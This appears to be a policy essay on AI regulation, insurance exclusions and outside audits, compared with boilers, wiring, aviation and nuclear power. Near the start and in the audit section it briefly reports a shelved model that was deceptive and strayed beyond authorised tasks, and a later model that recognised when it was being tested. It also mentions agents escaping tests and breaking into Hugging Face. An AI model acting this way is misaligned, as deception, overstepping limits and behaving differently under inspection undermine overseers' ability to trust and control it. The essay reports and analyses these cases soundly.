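OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than OpenAI wanted and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

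This is good evidence that a test can stop a commercial release. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as failure, so a less careful lab could have released a model with the same results. A lab that decides not to sell a model can also still let its own staff use it.

Tests may become harder to trust as models improve, because a model, unlike a steam boiler, may behave differently when it is being inspected. In a report quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

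### What insurers are excluding

Insurers have pulled back from generative AI faster than most buyers. Since January 2026, they have been able to use standard wording that excludes it from general liability policies, which cover a business when it injures someone or damages their property. Rosanes (2026) describes three versions of this wording in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. One of the others excludes only advertising-related harms, and the other excludes only harm from products and finished work.

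By the middle of the year, a review of state filings had found 2,369 such exclusions in force across 49 states. The review counted entries in filings, so it doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026), adds that no insurance product filed with state regulators replaces the cover these exclusions remove. Regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites.

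Some of the AI exclusions that insurers have proposed are very broad. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a customer's lawyer claimed that AI had written a faulty safety notice, Berkley could refuse to pay, even if a person had written it. Other insurers may never use the exclusions they have filed. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to do so.

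Insurers find AI hard to price for two main reasons. They cannot easily see how a customer uses it, so they can't tell careful customers from careless ones. And a fault in one popular model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. A fire insurer can pay for one burnt mill out of the premiums of a thousand others, but not if all the mills burn on the same day. CSIS also points to the range of past losses, from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

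A few companies sell insurance for AI. AIUC covers up to $50 million per customer if the customer's agent passes an audit against its standard, AIUC-1. Outside testers repeat their checks every quarter. The voice-generation company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026. Like the boiler insurers, AIUC combines inspection with cover, which gives it a financial reason to make its audits effective. But AIUC also benefits if buyers think they need its audits and policies, and there is no public claims record yet to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

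### Has the insurers' retreat slowed adoption?

CSIS argues that for many American businesses, an activity they cannot insure "is effectively prohibited". It predicts that if more insurers exclude AI from their policies, companies will avoid AI and adoption will slow. Fathom paid for the research, and CSIS recommends licensing the kind of independent verifiers that Fathom proposes.

The available figures show no slowdown so far. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts business use at 19.8% in early May 2026. Together with the figures from Kent Applied, that gives three points on the same survey question:

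| Survey period ending | Businesses using AI | Change since previous row |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% | |
| 3 May 2026 | 19.8% | 2.5 points |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% | 4.8 points |

Adoption rose almost twice as much in the second period, when more insurance exclusions were in force. It might have risen faster without them, but if losing insurance effectively prohibited adoption, we would expect some sign of that in these numbers.

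The exclusions may not have had time to affect AI use. A business usually gets new terms when its policy renews, and many owners do not read them. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, tells insurance brokers that most of their clients have not checked their cover. Rosanes (2026), in *Most carriers are silent on AI*, reports that most insurers' policies still do not mention AI either way. An exclusion can discourage a business from using AI only if the business knows about it, though a few large rejected claims could quickly make more businesses aware.

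CSIS's main example also differs from AI in whether anyone checks for insurance. In 2012 the United States and Europe cut Iranian oil exports by denying tankers access to insurance, which worked because ports would not let uninsured tankers dock. Accountants don't have to show proof of insurance before using a chatbot. A lack of cover is more likely to slow adoption where customers require it, such as when a hospital requires its software suppliers to carry liability insurance that includes AI. A good test would compare businesses whose policies gained an AI exclusion with similar businesses whose policies did not, before and after renewal. CSIS says that states' approval of exclusions varies widely, so the comparison may be possible, but nobody seems to have published one.

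Large companies have accepted contracts that leave them with most of the risk. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a customer pays $200,000 a year and an AI mistake costs it $5 million, it can recover at most 4% of the loss from OpenAI. OpenAI and its main competitors do protect customers against some copyright claims. CSIS writes that large companies would refuse such terms from other suppliers but accept them from AI companies because they would otherwise have to go without the best models.

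The labs are also poorly insured. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. AI labs have kept selling their products without a limit on their liability, which nuclear investors in the 1950s wanted before they would start their reactors.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to fill the remaining gap, as one did for cyberattacks. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers mostly competed on price and did little to improve their customers' security. AI insurance could therefore become common without making AI much safer.

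### What the law requires

Most of the binding rules on general-purpose AI require companies to publish plans and report accidents, but few require them to get outside approval before release.

| Law | In force | Before release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | August 2023 | Security assessment and registration for many public services | Content controls |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Documentation, and the developer's own tests for the most capable models | Incident reports; the European Commission can test and restrict models |
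| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Assessment against the rules, often by the maker | Monitoring and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework and model report | Incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Published safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours; annual independent audit |

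China comes closest to premarket approval. A company there has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it releases a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The assessment mostly covers political content, so passing it is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe in other ways. Adoption still grew rapidly under these rules. China's official internet survey counted more than 500 million users of generative AI by June 2025, less than two years after the rules took effect.

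The European Union's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, also require evidence of compliance before a system is sold. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law that took effect six days earlier postponed them until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Until then, companies can keep selling these systems without that evidence.

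The three American state laws apply fully only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. None lets an official block a model's release. California requires a company to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, but the company assesses the risks itself. CSIS says that both New York and Illinois require outside audits, but the law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual outside audits.

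California's law requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The incidents they must report are mostly those that involve death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think an exemption for research puts tests like OpenAI's entirely outside the EU's AI Act. Bloomberg reported in December that the European Commission nevertheless planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from tests.

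For the United States, the six dates are as follows.

| | Chatbots | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | February 2023, after a free launch in November 2022 | 2024 |
| First working protection | Training to refuse harmful requests, from launch | Limits on access and human approval, from first sale |
| First independent check | Invited testers, before March 2023 | Tests by American and British government institutes, 2024 |
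| First binding requirement | California's SB 53, January 2026 | The same law, for agents built on frontier models |
| First widely known serious incident | Lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, October 2024 | Espionage campaign using AI agents, disclosed November 2025 |
| Mass adoption | Unclear | Unclear |

Outside testing of general-purpose AI models and agents began early, but it covered only a few models, and companies could refuse it. The first American law specifically on frontier models took effect more than three years after ChatGPT was released.

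### Proposals for audits and waiting periods

Brundage and colleagues propose independent audits of whole AI companies as well as the models they sell. Auditors would examine security against theft, how managers make safety decisions and how staff use unreleased models. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

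Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, shelved its successor the same month and released another model in November. An annual audit like Illinois's could show whether a company generally follows its own procedures, but could easily miss a model released and withdrawn between audits.

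Other proposals would license the auditors. From July 2027, Connecticut will license up to five verification bodies to check particular uses of AI in a voluntary trial. A company that passes can cite the result as evidence if somebody sues it. In Congress, a bipartisan draft bill would make the largest developers hire a licensed verifier within a year and repeat the process every six months. It would also override state laws on developing AI models for three years, which could remove some of the duties that Illinois and New York have just introduced.

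In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs and government power to block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The waiting period is unusual because it restricts a lab's use of its own model, whether or not the lab sells it. Suppose a lab finishes a much stronger model every six months and uses each one to help build the next. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle from about 180 days to between 240 and 270, so the lab would produce a quarter to a third fewer models. The delay would be smaller if staff kept working with the older model during the wait.

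David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep rivals out. Anthropic, a leading lab, can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. A rule covering only the most capable models would spare most small companies, but it could still hold back those about to catch up. An American law also would not bind Chinese labs.

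Sixty to 90 days may also not be long enough. METR thinks explaining a single serious incident could take months, and testers would have less time than that to look for problems nobody had noticed yet. Amodei's waiting period would also begin only once the stronger model existed. By then the lab would already be running it in tests, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Of Amodei's proposals, placing evaluators inside the labs would have given the best chance of noticing the agents' message board before the attack.

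## Why the check came first in some cases and later in others

The table gives the six dates for fifteen cases. "Check" is the first test, inspection or audit by an outsider, and "rule" is the first binding requirement.

| Case | First sale | Protection | Check | Rule | Known incident | Mass adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory boilers, France | After 1815 | By 1823 | 1823 | 1823 | After 1823 | 1860s–1880s |
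| Factory boilers, Britain | Before 1815 | By 1817 | 1854 | 1902 | 1815 | Before the 1860s |
| Factory boilers, US | Unclear | Unclear | 1866 | After 1906, by state | 1816 (steamboats) | Unclear |
| Indoor wiring, US | By January 1881 | By 1881 | 1881 | October 1881 | May 1881 | Probably 1920s |
| Overhead lines, New York | 1880 | 1882 | 1887 | 1884, enforced 1889 | 1888 | Unclear |
| Airlines, US | 1914 | By 1925 | 1926 | 1926 | 1908 | Early 1970s |
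| Nuclear power, US | 1955 | Before sale | Before sale | 1954 | 1979 | Mid-1970s |
| Dalkon Shield, US | 1971 | None | None before sale | 1976 | By 1974 | Before mid-1974 |
| AI medical devices, US | About 1995 | From first sale | Usually before sale | 1976 | None comparable | Unclear |
| Card payments on the web, US | By mid-1994 | August 1994 | 1995 | 2001 | 2000 | 2007 |
| Rented virtual machines | 2006 | 2006 | 2009 | 2011, US agencies only | 2019 | Probably early 2020s |
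| Level 2 driving software | 2015 | 2015 | 2016 | 2021 | 2016 | Unclear |
| Driverless taxis, US | 2020 | Before sale | By 2018 | 2014 | 2018 | Not yet |
| Chatbots, US | February 2023 | 2022 | Before March 2023 | January 2026 | October 2024 | Unclear |
| AI agents, US | 2024 | 2024 | 2024 | January 2026 | November 2025 | Unclear |

### How the answer depends on the measure

We can tell whether the check came before mass adoption in nine of the fifteen cases, counting driverless taxis, which have not reached it. The check came first in seven, and the exceptions are British factory boilers and the Dalkon Shield. But only nuclear power, AI medical devices and driverless taxis clearly had an outside check before first sale. A well-known incident came before the first rule in nine of all fifteen cases. People who think security comes first can therefore find a majority in the table, and so can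 people who think disaster comes first.

Most makers had some protection in place when they first sold a technology or soon afterwards. The cases differ much more in how long outsiders took to check that protection. British factories used boilers for at least 39 years before anyone offered regular inspections, and American airlines flew for 12 years before federal inspectors arrived. Within about three years of going on sale, every technology in the table released after 1990 had been examined by somebody outside the company. These checks varied widely in quality, and shoppers learned much less from an uninvited attack on Netscape's encryption than airline passengers did from a federal inspection.

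### Who pays when something goes wrong

One explanation for these differences comes from the economics of computer security. In the 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson compares how banks handled fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security than European ones but suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

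Anderson expects trouble whenever the people who could protect a system are not the people who suffer if it fails. In an example he borrows from the economist Hal Varian, a computer owner might pay $100 for software that protects the machine from attack, but probably wouldn't pay even $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon.

New York's electricity fits this explanation well, because fire insurers lost money from bad indoor wiring but not from deaths in the street. The victims' influence also matters. Fressoz writes that many of the Parisians who fought the new gas and steam plants owned property nearby and feared it would lose value. Most of the people at risk from British factory boilers were workers, who probably had less influence over Parliament.

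Online card payments fit this explanation less well. Merchants bore much of the cost of fraud, but most refused to adopt SET, the card companies' more secure system, because they would have lost customers by using it. A company that bears a loss has a reason to prevent it only if prevention costs less than the loss.

Anderson also explains why a software company may leave security until later even if it will eventually pay for the failures. Software is expensive to write and almost free to copy, many programs become more useful as more people use them, and customers find it costly to switch. The company that wins customers first may therefore keep them for years. Anderson thinks it is rational in such a market to say "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Waymo had to move more slowly because it would be responsible for its taxis' crashes.

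### When buyers cannot judge quality

Buyers may also be unable to tell a secure product from an insecure one. Anderson illustrates this with an example based on the work of the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. A buyer with an even chance of getting either kind would pay the average, $2,000. At that price, the owners of good cars refuse to sell. Buyers realise that only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $1,000.

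A trustworthy inspection would let the owner of a good car sell it for $3,000 instead of $1,000, so any inspection that cost less than $2,000 would be worth buying. The same incentive helps explain why some established airlines wanted federal inspection in the 1920s, when the public could not easily tell them from reckless barnstormers.

The cloud computing market grew rapidly even though few customers could judge the quality of Amazon's hypervisor. They could start with unimportant work, rely on Amazon's reputation and leave if something went wrong. Buyers need less evidence about quality when they have other ways to limit their losses.

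Inspection also helps only if the inspector has a reason to be strict. Under the Orange Book, the US government evaluated computer systems that it planned to use itself. Under a later European scheme and its international successor, the Common Criteria, the seller paid for the evaluation and could look for the most lenient evaluator. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed Common Criteria evaluations and found none satisfactory, though disputed cases are likely to be worse than average.

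He adds that a certificate can even harm the user. Suppose somebody forges your digital signature and you challenge it in court. If the signing product has a certificate, the judge may be less willing to make its maker release the technical documents you need.

### Early control and late knowledge

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different problem. While a technology is new, society can control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His remedies included keeping alternatives available and choosing technologies that people could correct cheaply after a mistake, which is why he preferred many small installations to a few very large ones.

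American medical devices fit the dilemma. About 8,000 were already on sale by the time Congress was ready to regulate them, and Congress let them stay on the market. French boilers are an exception, because a country that adopts a technology late can learn from accidents elsewhere. France still had only about two hundred steam engines when explosions in Britain and the United States gave its officials the knowledge they needed.

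*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that the dilemma is real but often manageable. New technologies frequently cause harm in familiar ways. A new engine may burn fuel differently, but regulators already know how smoke harms lungs. They still tend to act late, and millions of polluting cars were on the road before governments made manufacturers cut emissions. Control took longest when scientists first had to discover how the harm happened, as with the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer.

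Collingridge saw nuclear power as a prime example of his dilemma, but the article counts it as a success. Although nobody could reliably calculate the risk of a reactor accident, there were few reactors, technically competent organisations ran them, and engineers could add several layers of safeguards. The article concedes that a few decades may be too short a time to judge a technology whose worst accidents are very rare.

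A small installed base makes early control easier, as it did in France, but does not guarantee it. Amazon's cloud and ChatGPT both started with no users, and no government required a check then. A large installed base does not always prevent regulation either. Many merchants were already selling online when the card companies issued their security rules, but they had to accept the rules because they needed to take cards.

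Scientists have occasionally accepted limits before anyone was hurt. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA). Some feared this might create a dangerous microbe, and biologists paused certain experiments. In February 1975, a meeting at Asilomar, California, recommended resuming most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. Control was relatively easy, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, because public agencies funded much of the research and the researchers were a small, closely connected group. Few of them had a product to sell. The feared disaster never happened, but nobody could measure the risk at the time, so the scientists may have judged it well or been lucky.

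### Licences and large buyers

A check can come early if somebody has the power to refuse permission. Nuclear power fits this explanation best, since no company could run a reactor without a federal licence. Two kinds of IUD provide a closer comparison, because the FDA could require approval for copper ones but not for the plastic Dalkon Shield.

A large buyer can have similar power. Federal agencies required cloud providers to go through FedRAMP, and the providers complied because the agencies' business was valuable. The US government was also a huge buyer of computers in the 1980s, but it could not create a large market for systems with the highest Orange Book rating, because most agencies could meet their own rules with cheaper systems.

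Early checks do not require a government either. Thousands of American building owners bought electric light separately, but most of them needed fire insurance, so a few insurers could make those owners accept an inspection. The card companies had the same kind of power over online shops from the beginning but did not use it until 2001, perhaps partly because merchants were paying for much of the fraud.

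### Visible harm and the inquiries that changed nothing

Governments also find it easier to act when harm is sudden, visible and easy to trace to its cause. The Grand Canyon collision of 1956 led Congress to create a new aviation agency two years later.

Boiler explosions were just as sudden and visible, but the British Parliament did not regulate factory boilers until 1902, after inquiries in 1817, 1819, 1832, 1844 and 1870. Fressoz blames the delay on the factory owners' political strength. Other dangers also drew attention away from boilers. Boiler explosions killed 822 people in Britain between 1852 and 1879, while methane explosions killed 4,200 miners.

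Hidden harm is even less likely to lead to a rule. American companies did not have to report most cyberattacks, and kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). Congress did not pass a broad reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022. Slow harm causes a similar delay. Trout gives the example of asbestos, which workers breathed in the 1950s and 1960s, decades before the most expensive lawsuits.

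### When does insurance reduce risk?

Insurers may demand an early check if they can estimate what a failure would cost them. Indoor wiring fits this pattern, because fire insurers already knew the value of the buildings they covered. Nuclear power is an exception, because government reviewers were checking reactor designs even though insurers had no record of reactor accidents to base an estimate on.

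Even when insurers do get involved, moral hazard, the carelessness that insurance can encourage, may cancel out their efforts. Trout, who works for the AI insurance company AIUC, argues that insurance reduces harm only if two conditions hold:

- The policyholder was taking too little care to begin with. A company may do this because it could never pay for all the damage it might cause, because it is racing a competitor, or because its founders are overconfident.
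- The insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard. This is more likely if the insurer has a few large customers, specialises in their industry or belongs to them. It also helps if the law is clear about who must pay.

Trout thinks insurance is most useful when an accident would mainly hurt people who did not buy the product, because they cannot take their business elsewhere.

Trout's evidence is encouraging but mixed. American states made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Trout credits insurers' inspectors and engineers, but factories were also buying better machines. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a reactor would have a serious incident about once in 400 years of operation, while a government report estimated once in 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies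 one incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years. Trout says the insurers' figure was roughly right, but the comparison is fair only if both estimates covered the same kind of incident.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to turn out like cyber insurance, which they think did little to reduce attacks. Insurers had too few reports to learn how often attacks happened. They judged customers mainly by questionnaires, which could not show whether a safeguard was set up properly. Most based premiums on a customer's revenue or industry, so companies saved little by being careful. Some lawyers supplied by insurers discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had failed, because a victim might use the record in court. In 2019 and 2020, an unexpected surge in ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays, led insurers to double or triple many premiums.

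Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for driverless cars, because crashes are hard to hide and common enough to count. Many failures of chatbots and agents are harder to see. If a criminal uses AI to write an attack program, the victim and the insurer may never find out that AI was used.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved and now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic safeguards, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. He also argues that even crude premiums discourage risk, because a company that does more of a dangerous activity pays more. Such premiums give a company a reason to do less of the activity but not to do it more safely, so this argument only partly answers Schwarcz and Wolff's objection.

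Both sides agree that the law should require companies to disclose more. *Security Economics* (Anderson, 2012) gives an example of how this can help. After American states required companies to tell customers when their data was stolen, a company might have to write to five million people, and the expense was large enough to interest insurers.

The disagreement is hardest to settle for catastrophes. Trout expects insurers to work hardest at preventing very large losses, because learning from experience could ruin them. Weil, who also wants AI developers to carry compulsory insurance, notes that insurers cannot cover the most extreme disasters. A $20 billion claim would ruin an insurer with $10 billion, and a $200 billion claim would cost it no more. Trout's argument is therefore plausible only for losses that the insurer could pay.

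Insurers can also respond to a catastrophe by withdrawing cover. After paying $32.5 billion in claims for the attacks of 11 September 2001, they sharply reduced terrorism cover or stopped offering it. Major building projects stalled because banks would not lend without that cover, and the government had to intervene. Many insurers now exclude AI from their policies without waiting for a catastrophe.

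### What fifteen cases can support

Seven explanations are a lot for fifteen cases. They are who bears the loss, whether buyers can judge quality, how early the harm is known, the size of the installed base, the presence of a licensing body or large buyer, the visibility of the harm, and whether insurers can price it. If each could simply be present or absent, there would be

2⁷ = 128

possible combinations. Fifteen cases can cover at most 15 of them, so nobody could separate the effects of all seven by comparing the rows.

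The explanations also tend to occur together. American nuclear power had a licensing authority, a handful of buyers, a widely feared danger and no installed base. Any of these might explain why the check came first. Most of the cases are American, and several were chosen partly because they are famous.

The cases are also not independent. French officials borrowed safety devices from a British committee, American boiler insurers followed a British model, and Edison wanted electrical inspectors like those who examined New York's boilers. If a successful institution in one industry inspires a similar one in the next, two early checks may come from one good idea. Past cases can show that a sequence is possible, but counting them does not give the odds for the next technology.

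Comparing similar cases is more useful. Indoor wiring and street lines used the same technology in the same city. Copper and plastic IUDs did the same job, and Level 2 cars and driverless taxis share the same roads. In all three pairs, the check came earlier, or was stricter, where somebody had both a reason to demand it and the power to refuse. New York's fire insurers had both for indoor wiring. In 1887, the city's Board of Electrical Control had a reason to demand safer street lines, but the companies could still delay the city in court. Three pairs are not enough to prove a rule, and the card companies' long wait is a clear exception. Still, this explanation accounts for more of the cases in the table than any of the seven explanations alone.

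### Where AI differs

AI spreads faster than any earlier technology in the table, and into many industries at once. Brundage and colleagues contrast it with technologies such as cars and aircraft, which companies used for more specific purposes. An aviation regulator could concentrate on aircraft, but a doctor, a bank's programmers and a child may all use the same AI model for different things. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among technologies so loosely defined that a rule may cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

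Frequent updates to a model quickly make an audit of it out of date, but they also make mistakes easier to correct, which Collingridge would have welcomed. A developer loses this advantage if it publishes the model for anyone to download, because it cannot recall the copies.

General-purpose AI also has no agreed requirement to verify against. AWS could prove that its isolation engine kept customers' data apart because engineers could define that separation precisely. Nobody has written an equally precise definition of a helpful and harmless answer. Schwarcz and Wolff find little agreement on how to make AI safer beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

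Without a proof, developers depend on testing, which favours attackers when a system is large. Anderson imagines a program with a million faults, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one:

1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1

A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's fault is only

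10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1%

Anderson puts the chance at 10%, but his own figures give 1%. One of his solutions is to make the part that matters for security small enough to check completely, as AWS later did. Nobody knows how to do that with a large AI model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training.

AI does have the advantage of being easier to test than nuclear power. Trout points out that testers can attack a working AI system cheaply, whereas nobody could melt down a series of commercial reactors to study the results.

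Finally, some possible AI disasters might be too large to learn from. Engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes, but that works only if each crash is small enough for the industry and society to recover. A good record so far is also weak evidence about rare events. ChatGPT has been public for four years without causing a global catastrophe. If the yearly chance of one were constant at *p*, the chance of four quiet years would be

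(1 − p)⁴

The chance of four quiet years stays above 5% until the yearly risk *p* reaches about 53%. Four quiet years therefore cannot rule out even a very high yearly risk, and they are even weaker evidence about more capable models not yet built.
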